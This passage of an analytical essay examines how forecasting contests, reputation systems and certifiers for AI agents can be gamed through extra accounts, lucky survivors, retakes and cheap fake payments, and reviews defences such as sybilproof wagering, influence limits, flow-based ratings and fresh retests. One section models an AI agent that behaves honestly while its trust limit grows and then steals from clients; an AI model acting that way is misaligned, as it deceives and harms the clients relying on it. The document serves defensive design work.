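An ordinary entrant also gains more by opening accounts than by forecasting well. In a contest of ten, an entrant who improves their score from 0.75 to 0.84, while the others stay at 0.75, raises their chance of winning from 10% to 10.9%. Opening a second account instead would raise it to 18.2%. No forecaster with one account can have more than a 2/*n* chance, or 20% in this contest.

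I-ELF resists inaccurate attackers better than ELF does because accuracy decides the contest once there are enough events. But the number of events its guarantee requires grows with roughly the square of the number of accounts, from about 340,000 events for ten accounts to about 60 million for 100. An attacker who forecasts as well as the best of the other forecasters gains as much from extra accounts as under ELF, however many events there are.

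Witkowski and colleagues do not discuss extra accounts, and their model takes the number of forecasters as given. ELF therefore solves the problem of dishonest forecasts for a contest that can already limit each person to one account.

### Wagers that nobody gains by splitting

A contest can prevent players from gaining by opening extra accounts if it bases payouts on the amount wagered rather than the number of accounts. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, studied contests in which players submit forecasts with wagers and the organiser divides the pooled wagers among them. They call the rule for dividing the pool sybilproof if players with the same forecast can split their combined wager among any number of accounts without changing their combined payout or anyone else's.

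Their rule, weighted-score wagering, pays a player who wagers *m*ᵢ and scores *s*ᵢ

*m*ᵢ × (1 + *s*ᵢ − *A*),

where *A* is the average score of all players, weighted by their wagers. Someone who wagers $10 and scores 0.9 when the average is 0.7 gets back $12.

To see why the rule is sybilproof, suppose someone divides a wager of *W* among several accounts with the same forecast. All the accounts get the same score *s*. The split doesn't change the weighted average *A*, which depends on how much money is wagered on each forecast, not on how many accounts hold it. Each account receives its wager times 1 + *s* − *A*, so together they receive *W*(1 + *s* − *A*), the same as one account would have received. Other players' payouts stay the same because their wagers, scores and *A* have not changed.

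Making opposite forecasts from different accounts doesn't help either. If a player wagers *W* in total, the other players wager *O*, and the pot is *M* = *W* + *O*, a one-point drop in the player's average score costs them *W* × *O*/*M*. The player therefore does best by reporting their true belief from every account. Suppose a player believes 80% and has $100 in a pot of $1,000. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.84. Splitting the money equally between an account that forecasts 0% and one that forecasts 100% gives an average score of 0.5, which lowers the player's expected payout by about $31. In a contest with a prize for the top score, the same pair would be the best possible entry, because one account is certain to get a perfect score.

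Weighted-score wagering also defeats an attack on sites that rank people by how far they beat the average. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could open many puppet accounts and use them to answer the same questions badly. If ten forecasters all score 0.8 and one of them adds 90 puppets that score zero, the average of everyone else falls from 0.8 to 0.07, and that forecaster appears outstanding. The other nine benefit too, so the attack works best on questions that few people have answered. With wagers, the attacker would have to fund the puppets' bets, and the honest forecasters would win a share of that money.

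Lambert and colleagues proved that hardly any other rule will do. Assume that payouts vary smoothly with forecasts and wagers, and that a rule meets five conditions:

- The organiser pays out exactly what the players put in.
- Payouts do not depend on who the players are.
- Honest forecasts maximise expected payouts.
- When one player's change of forecast raises their own expected payout, it never raises anyone else's.
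- The rule is sybilproof.

The rule must then be weighted-score wagering, although the scoring rule inside it may change with the size of the pot.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the factor 1 + *s* − *A* is never more than 2 and nobody can win more than they wagered. At a racetrack, by contrast, a winning bet on an outsider can return many times the stake. Lambert and colleagues also describe a rule with unlimited returns that is still sybilproof, but honest forecasts are no longer always optimal under it.

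An organiser can also use the formula to run a contest with a single prize, by drawing the winner at random, with each player's chance equal to their share of the payouts. When all wagers are equal, this method is the same as ELF except that it multiplies differences in score by (*n* − 1)/*n*. A player with $10 in a pot of $100 has about a 10% chance of winning, whether the money is in one account or split across 91. An attacker with average forecasts would have to wager $910 to have a 91% chance against nine rivals with $10 each.

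### Free money for the average forecast

Winnings from weighted-score wagering are not always evidence of skill, because a player can make a guaranteed profit whenever the other players disagree, as Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. Suppose two players wager $100 each on forecasts of 20% and 80%, and a third wagers $100 on 50%. Under the quadratic rule, the third player scores 0.75 whatever happens. One of the other two scores 0.36 and the other 0.96, so the average of all three is 0.69. The third player gains $6 in either case, and any forecast between about 42% and 58% would also have guaranteed a profit.

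Such a player could win $60 over ten similar rounds without a loss while knowing nothing about the events. They need some idea of what the others will report, and Chen and colleagues note that players who submit forecasts simultaneously don't have this information. But many forecasting sites publish the crowd's view. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom ranked in the top 50 on the forecasting website Metaculus, estimated that a newcomer who copied the community's median forecast could reach the top 100 within a few months. The site's points favoured people who answered many questions, and Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of its top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast.

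Chen and colleagues' remedy compares each player's score with the score that the average of the other players' forecasts would have earned, rather than with the average of their scores. In the example, the player who reports 50% then gains nothing, and the organiser keeps $9 of the $300 pot. The new rules are consistent with the uniqueness theorem because they drop two of its conditions. They allow the organiser to make a profit, and they sometimes allow one player's better forecast to help another. Honesty remains optimal, and Chen and colleagues proved that, for one family of these rules, nobody can expect to gain by splitting a wager.

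Paleka and colleagues similarly conclude that AI benchmarks should measure how much a model improves on the human crowd's forecast. This figure is more useful to someone choosing a forecasting agent, since the crowd's forecast is often available for free.

### What a reputation should count

A marketplace could use these results to build a reputation system, but a sybilproof payment rule does not by itself make reputations sybilproof, because that also depends on how clients convert winnings into trust.

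Suppose bets are at fair odds, so that someone without knowledge breaks even on average. An operator with $1,024 and no skill opens 1,024 accounts with $1 each. Like the stock-tip swindler, it assigns each account a different sequence of ten yes-or-no calls, and each account bets everything it has on every call. One account ends up with $1,024 and the others with nothing. Alternatively, the operator could put all its money into a single account and bet the full balance on each of ten calls. The table compares the two plans under three ways of deciding how far to trust an account.

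| Clients base their trust on | One account with $1,024 | 1,024 accounts with $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| The balance, dollar for dollar | $1,024 of trust on average | $1,024 of trust |
| The percentage return | 1 chance in 1,024 of showing 102,300% | Certain to show 102,300% |
| Whether the balance has grown a hundredfold | 1 chance in 128, if it stops after seven right calls | Certain, with eight accounts to show |

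When trust is proportional to the balance, splitting money across accounts doesn't increase the operator's expected total trust. Fair bets move money between accounts without creating any, so the expected total is what the operator put in. Hiding the losing accounts doesn't help, because they are empty. The operator could have had the same $1,024 of trust by depositing the money without betting.

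The survivorship attack works again when clients look at percentage returns or a threshold. A percentage doesn't depend on the size of the stake, so the operator can stake one cent per account, for a total of $10.24. Most records that clients are likely to see, such as success rates, star ratings and leaderboard places, are percentages or thresholds.

Clients who judge by balances must also make sure the money stays in the account. If winnings still counted after a withdrawal, the operator could let one account win $1,000 from another, withdraw the money and do the same with a third. Money that has to stay in the account works much like the stakes Numerai's contestants put on their models.

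Balances measure wealth as well as skill, so a client who goes by them gives a rich operator a large amount of trust immediately and a skilled agent with $10 very little. Skill does show over time. An agent that is right 60% of the time and bets a fifth of its money at even odds will typically need about 115 bets to grow its balance tenfold, whereas an agent without skill has at most a 10% chance of ever doing so. But tenfold growth is a threshold, so a client who takes it as proof of skill again has to ask how many accounts the operator opened.

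The argument also depends on the odds being fair. Under weighted-score wagering, a player who reports the average forecast makes money without knowing anything about the events, so a large balance might show only that its owner copied the crowd. Chen and colleagues' correction therefore matters more for a reputation system than for a betting pool, where the players lose only a few dollars to the copier.

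### How contests enforce one entry each

Most contests don't require wagers, so they must limit entries by rule. Metaculus lets anyone open an account and compete for free. Its general rules, last changed in June 2025, allow one entry per person. Anyone who enters more than once, such as by using several email addresses, identities or devices, forfeits all their entries and faces disqualification. Bots cannot win prizes unless a contest specifically allows them, although people may use AI tools to help with their own forecasts. Winners may have to prove their identity and fill in tax forms before they are paid.

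Identity checks on winners make it hard for one person to collect several prizes, but they don't reveal a winner's losing accounts. Someone who enters 20 accounts and wins with one can pass the check with a genuine passport. To catch them, the organiser would have to compare the winning account's forecasts, devices or payment details with those of the losing accounts.

Individual contests have adapted the rule. Metaculus's 2024 bot contest allowed one bot per person or team and required the bots to forecast without human help. A 2025 contest with the research organisation RAND limited each person to one account, but let people who already had an account open another with a university or other institutional email address (Metaculus, 2025). Only undergraduates could win prizes, so the exception probably helped the organisers check who was a student. It also meant that a second account on the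 site was no longer clear evidence of cheating, because some honest entrants had two.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) announced a $10,000 prize pool and said readers were welcome to create a bot account. The contest ranks entrants by the forecasts that stood on January 17, 2026, so nobody can improve an entry after seeing how events unfold. The fixed date doesn't prevent someone from using several accounts to forecast different scenarios beforehand.

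The rules for AI forecasters go further. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) offered $58,000 in prizes and allowed one prize-eligible bot per user. Each bot had to publish its reasoning with every forecast. Its maker had to be willing to share the code or a description of how it worked, and to let a member of Metaculus inspect the code. A limit on eligible bots prevents selection only if users must name their eligible bot before the questions resolve. Otherwise they could run several and claim the prize with the best.

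Inspecting a bot's code can show whether a person is secretly making its forecasts, and comparing the code of two bots may show that they are copies. Inspecting only the winner's code would not expose a survivorship attack, since the winner is a real bot that made real forecasts. The published reasoning may be more useful for detecting such an attack, because Metaculus can compare it across all the bots, including the losers. But two copies of a bot with different instructions could give quite different reasons.

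Metaculus (2026) reports that it scored 173 bots, 111 of them run by outsiders, on 297 questions in the spring contest. If the 111 outside bots had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A client hiring the winner should allow for that even if every entrant obeyed the rules. The series continued in the summer with a prize pool of $50,000 per season and 300 to 500 questions (Metaculus, 2026), so a client can also check whether a winning bot does well again the next season.

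Public reports of people breaking Metaculus's one-entry rule are hard to find. Few people may try, or the site may deal with them quietly or not notice them. The best-documented violations happened elsewhere. Baidu used 30 accounts in the ImageNet contest, and someone reportedly opened thousands at Numerai. The large number of submissions made the accounts conspicuous in both cases, but someone who enters two opposite sets of forecasts in a forecasting contest needs only one extra account.

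## Limiting how much trust a record can unlock

A marketplace can accept that it will sometimes trust the wrong agent, and limit how much damage that agent can do. This is useful because it is hard for a contest organiser to detect a forecaster who opens one extra account, or for a client to detect that an agent's good record is luck.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent member, however many members there are. A limit per member is not enough where accounts are free, because an attacker with a thousand accounts that can each do $10 of damage can do $10,000. The marketplace therefore needs a limit that covers all of an attacker's accounts together.

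### The influence limiter

In 2007, Resnick and Sami introduced a method that limits how much trust a record can unlock, which they summarise in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They designed it for recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what another person will like.

When someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the same item, the system can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Each rater has an allowance that limits the harm their next rating can do. The allowance starts at *c*/*n*, rises when a rating improves a prediction, and falls when a rating makes one worse. The system reduces the weight of any rating that could do more harm than the allowance permits.

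The harm a rater does can therefore never exceed the good they have already done by more than *c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* accounts can do at most *c* of net damage, whatever ratings the accounts give and however few honest raters there are. The site sets *c* to the damage it will tolerate and *n* to the number of accounts it wants to withstand.

To provide this protection, the system largely ignores newcomers' first ratings, even honest ones. Suppose that *c* is 1, *n* is 1,000, and a rating with full weight can do at most 1 unit of harm. A newcomer's first rating then has a thousandth of full weight. If each of their ratings would reduce the error by 0.1 units at full weight, their allowance grows by 10% per rating and they reach full weight after 73 ratings. By then the system has lost about 6 units of improvement. To withstand a million accounts, it would make newcomers wait for 145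 ratings and lose about 13.5 units. In general, the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*).

Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case. In their proof, attackers rate at random. Some of them will look well informed for a while, and no system can reliably distinguish them from honest raters until it has seen many ratings. A survivorship attack exploits the same difficulty, so the necessary record length also grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. No useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of accounts, because it would have to ignore every rater.

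The influence limiter works against lucky accounts as well as dishonest ones, since a lucky account must improve the user's predictions before it can do much harm. But it works only if the user eventually finds out which items were good. It also counts only a rating's immediate effect, so it misses attacks that mislead the system about later items.

### DSybil and the trouble with trial periods

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, presents a defence for sites where items, such as news stories or downloads, are either good or bad. An attacker may use any number of accounts over time, as long as no more than *M* of them vote for the same item.

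In DSybil, every account starts with no trust. The system recommends an item if its voters have enough trust between them, and if no item has enough support, it recommends one at random. When an item without enough support turns out to be good, its voters with no trust first split a small fixed amount, and then the trust of all its voters doubles. When a recommended item turns out to be bad, its voters lose half their trust. But when an item with enough support turns out to be good, nobody gains trust, because the user was already getting enough help.

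Without this last rule, an attacker could gain trust by voting for items that were going to succeed anyway. Yu and colleagues criticise trial periods for a similar reason. If an account earned trust after ten votes for good items, an attacker could cast those ten votes and then cheat. The user would have gained nothing from the trial, because the system ignores votes from accounts still on trial.

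The number of bad recommendations grows at most in proportion to *D* × log *M*. *D* is the smallest number of honest voters with tastes like the user's who together cover a large share of the good items, for example 60%. Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from the news site Digg. With 10 billion hostile votes on each item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6% if the user had joined a day before the attack began, and to 4% if they had joined a month before. An attacker would need about a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes on an item, because DSybil would require each account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week.

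DSybil does not need *M* in advance, whereas the influence limiter needs a value for *n*. However, DSybil depends on users who return often and on a few honest voters who share their tastes. It also counts all bad recommendations equally, regardless of the loss each one causes. A client buying one-cent services could tolerate 12% bad choices more easily than one choosing an agent to run its payroll, for whom that rate would be unacceptable.

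### Why a reputation needs a starting point

The influence limiter and DSybil calculate trust from one user's point of view. A single public score for each account is much harder to protect. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation rule is sybilproof. Under a symmetric rule, an account's score depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, not on which account is which. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, is one such rule. It gives a web page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it.

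An attacker can defeat any such rule by copying the whole network, creating a double of every account and repeating all the trust links among the doubles. Because both halves have the same pattern, the double of the top-rated account gets the same score as the original, so the attacker owns an account that shares first place. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem: no symmetric rule can prevent attackers from improving their rank, even if they can add only one account.

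The copy is useless if the calculation starts from the relying party's own contacts, because none of them links to it. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman therefore treats full personalisation as a necessary condition for a sybilproof system. One personalised rule, maximum flow, treats each trust link as a pipe of a certain width and scores an account by the most water that could flow to it from the relying party. An attacker can lay pipes of any width between its own accounts but cannot widen the pipes that lead to them from honest accounts.

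Loiseau notes that extra accounts cannot raise an attacker's score under maximum flow but may still improve its rank. For example, if some of a rival's flow passes through the attacker, the attacker can lower the rival's score by removing that link. PathRank avoids this problem because it ranks accounts by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the relying party. A rival whose shortest chain runs through the attacker is already further from the relying party than the attacker is, so the attacker gains no places by cutting the chain. But PathRank doesn't count how many separate contacts support an account, which is useful evidence of quality.

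### Anduin: ratings from payments

The payment-based ranking from researchers at Circle applies maximum flow to purchases by AI agents. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected records of 66 million x402 payments from March 23 to August 26, 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Suppose a buyer pays a weather service. Other buyers who pay the same service are co-users, and Anduin rates the other providers they pay. Each route runs from the buyer to the weather service, then to a co-user, and then to the new provider. Each link can carry as much as the buyer at one end has paid the provider at the other. If the buyer has paid the weather service $4, and a co-user has paid $8 to the weather service and $8 to a translation service, the translation service's rating is $4, because the buyer's own spending limits the flow.

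Suppose an attacker owns a translation service and wants to make it look popular. The attacker's other accounts can pay the service $1 million, and the attacker loses only the transaction fees because it owns both sides of the payment. But the flow can reach those accounts only through the weather service, and the links from the weather service to the accounts can carry only as much as the accounts have paid it, which the attacker doesn't get back. If the accounts have paid the weather service $2 in total, the translation service's rating cannot exceed $2, whether the attacker uses one account or 200.

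Ramji and colleagues prove this limit assuming that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers and that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's service.

Plain maximum flow gives many providers the same rating. It produced ties for 78% of buyers, so Ramji and colleagues tested two variants. The summed version lets every co-user draw separately on the buyer's full capacity, and the amplified version lets co-users share those extra copies. The limit on what an attacker can gain still holds for both.

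They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later bought from a new provider, with an average of 381 candidates each. The table shows how often each method ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and what an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

| Rating method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of attack | Share of the buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
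| Collaborative filtering (counting co-users) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to attack. The paper's best published pairing is slightly more favourable, with 23.6% accuracy and a 20% attack cost, but the two figures are based on different measures of payments. The accuracy figure uses logarithms of the amounts, and Ramji and colleagues do not report an attack cost for that version.

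Logarithms could make the attack much cheaper because they shrink large payments more than small ones. Suppose the buyer and an honest co-user have each paid the weather service $100, and the co-user has also paid $100 to an honest translation service. The logarithm turns each $100 into about 4.6. Fifty fake accounts that each pay ten cents to the weather service and ten cents to the attacker's service add up to almost 4.8, so the attacker overtakes the honest service for about $5 plus fees. Without logarithms, the attacker would have to spend about $100.

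The 20% figure is also an average for an attack on the whole group. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place with that buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of that spending. Reaching the top 25 for all 813 buyers would cost $554. A client that picks at random from a shortlist of 25 therefore gets much less protection than one that takes the top result.

These costs apply only if the attacker has no use for what it buys from honest providers. An operator whose agents need weather data anyway would get part of its rating at no extra cost.

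The 813 buyers are also an unusual group. Anduin's data for the 90 days before the test include 136,646 buyers, but only 3,656 of them bought anything in the following 30 days. The test also measures whether a rating predicts the next purchase, not whether the service is good. A new buyer gets no ratings until it has paid somebody, and a new provider gets none until a co-user has paid it, so providers face a form of newcomers' dues.

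### AgentValve: a limit on payments

A flow rating can limit each account's score and still let several accounts exploit the same trust. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, give an example in which an agent does 10 units of work for a client. The agent then reports that three accounts it secretly controls have each done 10 units of work for it. If the client extends its trust to all three, each can take work from the client and give nothing back.

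Seuken and Parkes studied systems in which nobody can verify such reports. They proved that these attacks are always possible if trusting an agent means trusting everyone it vouches for. A weaker form of passed-on trust can prevent the most profitable attacks, but not all of them.

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, addresses this by tying up trust while a payment is outstanding. Each trust link has a capacity measured in money. A payment goes through only if routes from the buyer to the provider have enough free capacity for the full amount, which AgentValve then reserves. If the buyer reports a good result, AgentValve frees the capacity and increases the buyer's direct link to the provider by the amount of the payment. After a bad result, it permanently removes the reserved capacity.

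Suppose that honest agents have two links to an attacker's accounts, each with a capacity of $10. The attacker can create thousands more accounts and link them to one another with capacities of $1,000 each, but honest buyers still can't have more than $20 at risk at any one time. A new provider can buy its first capacity with a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so putting $1,000 of clients' money at risk this way costs $1,000.

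In tests, the amount at risk stayed the same with 10,000 Sybil accounts, but it rose 10,000-fold under rules based on total feedback. This result follows directly from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

The share of honest payments that AgentValve would block is less predictable. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, and tested 100 payments of up to about $12 each. AgentValve let through 13% with the tightest limits on routes and 50% with the loosest. Of the 100 payments, 44 could not have crossed the network by any route. In a simulated network of 8,192 accounts with six links each, the loosest limits let every payment through. AgentValve therefore needs a much denser network than the one that existed in 2026.

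Processing a payment over a direct link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, at least four times the median x402 payment, so the system suits larger purchases.

Dishonest buyers can also attack AgentValve by leaving bad feedback that destroys trust between honest agents. They must first pay honest providers to gain any capacity, and for each dollar they pay, they can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of that trust, where *H* is the maximum number of links in a route. With a maximum of ten links, they can destroy at most $9 of trust for every $1 they pay.

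Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit covers only what buyers have at risk at one time, not their total losses over time. If a buyer does not notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the capacity becomes free again and the provider can repeat the fraud. For example, a buyer with a $10 limit could lose $200 in 20 payments.

Good conduct also raises the limit faster than it benefits the buyer. Suppose a client pays an agent $10 each for ten jobs that are worth $11 each to the client. The client has gained $10 in total, but its link to the agent has grown by $100. If the agent then takes $100 for a job it never does, the client ends up $90 worse off than if it had never used the agent. The influence limiter avoids this because a rater's allowance grows only by the amount the user benefits.

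### Lucky agents with real customers

Anduin and AgentValve make it expensive to create fake customers, but a lucky agent can attract real ones. If an operator's agents sell random share tips to honest buyers, as in the stock-tip fraud, most of the agents soon lose their customers. But an agent that happens to get ten tips right keeps its customers, who buy more and attract others.

Anduin will then find honest co-users who have paid this agent and rate it highly, even if the operator has spent nothing at other providers. The proof that limits an attacker's rating no longer applies, because Ramji and colleagues assume that a payment from an honest buyer reflects genuine service. AgentValve still limits the amount that the agent can put at risk, but the good feedback it got from customers through luck raises that limit.

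A marketplace can set limits that luck does not raise on average, using the same principle that protects a betting balance against split accounts. Each agent starts with a small limit, and each result multiplies the limit by a factor that averages 1 for an agent without skill. With yes-or-no calls, for example, the limit could double after a right call and drop to zero after a wrong one. If an operator runs 1,024 guessing agents that start with limits of $1 and cover every sequence of ten calls, one agent ends with a limit of $1,024 and the rest end with zero. If entry costs $1 per agent, the operator gains nothing on average, even if it can steal the full limit.

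A gentler version multiplies the limit by 1.2 after each correct forecast and by 0.8 after each wrong one. A guesser's limit still does not grow on average, but the limit of a forecaster who is right 60% of the time typically grows a thousandfold in about 340 forecasts.

Under this method, a clean safety record should unlock little trust. If an unfit agent avoids disaster in 999 jobs out of 1,000, each clean job can raise the limit by only about 0.1%, so 100 clean jobs would raise it by about 11%.

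To choose the factors, the marketplace must know how often unfit agents succeed, and operators will look for tasks where it has underestimated this rate. The limit must also apply to the total that all clients entrust to an agent, because if 100 clients each trust the lucky agent with $1,024, it can steal $102,400.

### When betrayal pays

A skilled agent can pass every test that screens out lucky records and still cheat once its limit is high enough. Suppose it earns an honest profit of *g* per period, can take a sum *S* at once by cheating, and has a probability δ of still operating in the next period. If it cheats, its operator needs *r* periods without income to rebuild the same position under a new identity.

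By staying honest, the agent would earn *g* now and *g* in each of those *r* periods, as long as it stayed in business. After that, the operator is in the same position either way. Cheating therefore pays when

*S* > *g*(1 + δ + δ² + … + δʳ) = *g*(1 − δʳ⁺¹)/(1 − δ).

If the operator can never replace the identity, the right-hand side becomes *g*/(1 − δ). The table shows the largest sum a client can put at risk without making cheating more profitable than honesty, as a multiple of the agent's honest profit per period.

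| Chance of staying in business each period | Spare identity ready | Five periods to rebuild | Twenty periods to rebuild | Identity cannot be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 1 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.9 | 19.0 | 100 |

An agent's long-term prospects hardly matter if its operator can quickly build another good record. An operator with many agents can do this while the current agent is still working, so such an operator belongs in the first column.

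The formula agrees with a standard result for the prisoner's dilemma. With the same payoffs as in Friedman and Resnick's model, Loiseau's slides show that players cooperate when δ is at least 1/2. This also holds for a large group whose members meet in random pairs, provided everyone can see everyone's reputation. If players remember only their past partners, cooperation in a group of 1,000 requires a δ of at least 0.9995. A shared record is therefore a strong deterrent, but only if cheats cannot escape it by switching to a new identity.

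Limiting an agent's total business reduces the possible loss but not necessarily the temptation. In the earlier example of a 5% fee and a 50% theft, stealing yields ten times the fee for one period, however much business the agent handles. A client can reduce the temptation by handing over the money in stages. If the agent receives $100,000 in ten equal parts, and the client checks each part before releasing the next, a theft yields $5,000, equal to the agent's honest fee for the period.

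Clients must also notice the theft. If they notice only half of all thefts, a cheating agent risks half its future profit. For an agent with an identity it cannot replace and a 90% chance of staying in business each period, the largest safe sum falls from 10 periods' profit to 5.5.

An agent that intends to cheat may stay honest for a long time because its limit is still rising. Suppose it can steal ten periods' profit and has an 85% chance of staying in business each period. Cheating already pays, but waiting one more period pays better if the amount it can steal will grow by more than about 6%. The agent will work honestly while its limit rises quickly and cheat when growth slows. Until then, its record looks the same as an honest agent's, so that record is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

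Pooling the records of an operator's agents helps deter theft by any one of them. If one agent's theft would cost the operator the future income of 50 similar agents, a client can safely put about 50 times as much at risk. But if all 50 agents steal at the same time, the operator's gain is also 50 times as large, and pooling no longer deters the theft. A marketplace can limit the damage by capping the total that clients have at risk across all of an operator's agents.

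These calculations don't apply to someone who doesn't care about the agent's future income, such as a hacker who has taken it over or an operator about to close down. The client's loss then depends entirely on what the agent can reach. The client therefore has to restrict the agent's access as well as its payments, for example by letting it work only on a copy of a database.

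## Certification that counts the failures

A client deciding how much access to give an agent can ask a third party to test it and certify that it is fit for a purpose. The certifier chooses the tasks, so the operator can't fill the record with easy jobs, and watches the agent do them, so the operator can't invent the results. But a client who sees only the certificate doesn't know how many attempts it took to pass.

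If a test passes unfit agents 5% of the time and operators may retake it as often as they like, an unfit agent has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Allowing only one attempt per certifier doesn't help if there are 20 certifiers with similar tests, because the operator can try them all and show only the certificate it gets. The operator would do even better with a lenient certifier. If one passes unfit agents 30% of the time, four attempts there give a 76% chance of a certificate.

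Partial retakes make it especially easy for an unfit agent to pass. The AI Assurance Lab, at the University of Massachusetts' medical school, lets applicants fix faults and pay for more testing, and decides whether a limited reassessment is enough. A limited reassessment saves money when a repair affects only one part of a system. But suppose a test has ten parts and an unfit agent passes each with probability 0.6, which gives it a 0.6% chance of passing all ten at once. If it may retake only the parts it failed, its chance rises to 17% with one retake of each and 52% with two, even if the operator repairs nothing.

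### Registration before the first result

Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling patients, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes. In 2007, the US FDA Amendments Act made registration compulsory for many drug and device trials and required their organisers to report the results.

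*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law. The share of trials registered rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results in the public registry rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 29 of the 101 trials did not have a positive result. Researchers left ten of these unpublished and published seven with a misleading interpretation. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 87% of the published trials were positive, but 71% of all the trials were. After the law, researchers published all six non-positive trials, one of them misleadingly.

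Six trials are too few to show how well the law prevents misleading reports. The study also covers only trials that supported an approved drug, so it leaves out drugs that never reached the market, whose makers had less reason to please the regulator.

Registration achieves much less when nobody enforces reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 trials, about 90% of those due, had no results in the registry in October 2020. The US law applied to only four of them. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work showing that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. Registered results may also differ from published ones. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between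 ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials they checked in leading journals.

A registry of agents could prevent the "ongoing" trick by setting an end date for each test in advance and counting missing results as failures. It would also need a stricter registration deadline than clinical trials have. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, US researchers have 21 days after enrolling the first patient to register a trial. An agent that does 100 jobs a day would finish 2,100 jobs in that time, so an operator running several agents could wait and register only the lucky ones. Each agent would therefore have to register before its first counted job.

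Operators could still test a thousand agents privately and register the best, but this does no harm if clients ignore the private results. The registry also has to show all of an operator's entries together, or the operator could register a thousand agents and advertise one.

### Disclosed attempts and limits on retakes

A certificate is more useful if it states how many attempts the agent needed, but clients also need to know what changed between attempts, because two agents with the same count can differ in how likely they are to be fit. With the earlier test, which 80% of fit agents and 1% of unfit ones pass, an agent that fails once and then passes unchanged has an 80% chance of being fit, the same as if a copy of it had failed first. If the operator instead found and repaired a real fault after the failure, and half of such repairs succeed, the chance is about 99%.

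Allowing a few retakes mostly helps honest operators. With two attempts, 96% of fit agents and 2% of unfit ones pass this test. With three, 99% and 3% do. Further attempts help few fit agents, since nearly all have already passed, but by the tenth, almost 10% of unfit agents have passed too. Two or three attempts are therefore enough for most purposes. The limit has to cover all of an operator's comparable agents together, across all certifiers. Otherwise, the operator can get more attempts by renaming the agent or going to another certifier.

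Alternatively, a certifier can allow unlimited retakes if each is harder than the last. Suppose that a guesser has an even chance on each question and must answer all of them correctly. If the test has eight questions at the first attempt, nine at the next, and one more each time after that, the guesser's total chance of ever passing is

1/2⁸ + 1/2⁹ + 1/2¹⁰ + … = 1/2⁷,

or at most 0.8%, however many times it tries.

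### A fresh test after selection

Retake limits don't work if the certifier can't tell which agents have the same operator. The certifier can still protect itself by retesting every agent that passes an entry test on tasks that nobody has seen.

Let α₁ be the chance that an unfit agent passes the entry test, and α₂ the chance that it passes the fresh one. If *N* unfit agents enter, about *N*α₁ pass the entry test by luck. Their luck doesn't help them on the fresh test, where each has the same chance α₂ as any other unfit agent. The expected number of false certificates is therefore

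*N* × α₁ × α₂.

In the earlier flood of about 10,100 agents, 101 unfit agents and 16 fit ones passed the test. If they take a fresh test with the same error rates, about one unfit agent and 13 fit ones pass. This raises the share of correct certificates from 14% to 93%, but a fifth of the fit agents that passed the entry test fail the fresh one.

Only the 117 agents that passed the entry test have to take the fresh test, so the fresh test can be much more thorough. If it is a week of supervised work costing $2,000 per agent, the certifier spends $234,000, whereas giving it to every entrant would cost $20 million.

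The certifier doesn't need to know *N* either, because it can count the agents that reach the fresh test, and the expected number of false certificates is at most that count times α₂. If a bigger flood sends 10,000 agents to the fresh test, the certifier can make the test stricter before it begins.

The chances of passing the two tests can be multiplied only if luck on one is independent of luck on the other. The earlier agent always cheats on one of 25 kinds of task, so it has a 60% chance of passing an entry test that covers ten kinds chosen at random. If the fresh test covers another ten kinds chosen at random from all 25, the agent's chance of passing both is 36%. If the certifier instead writes new tasks of the same ten kinds, the chance stays at 60%, because an agent that passed the first test is certain to pass the second.

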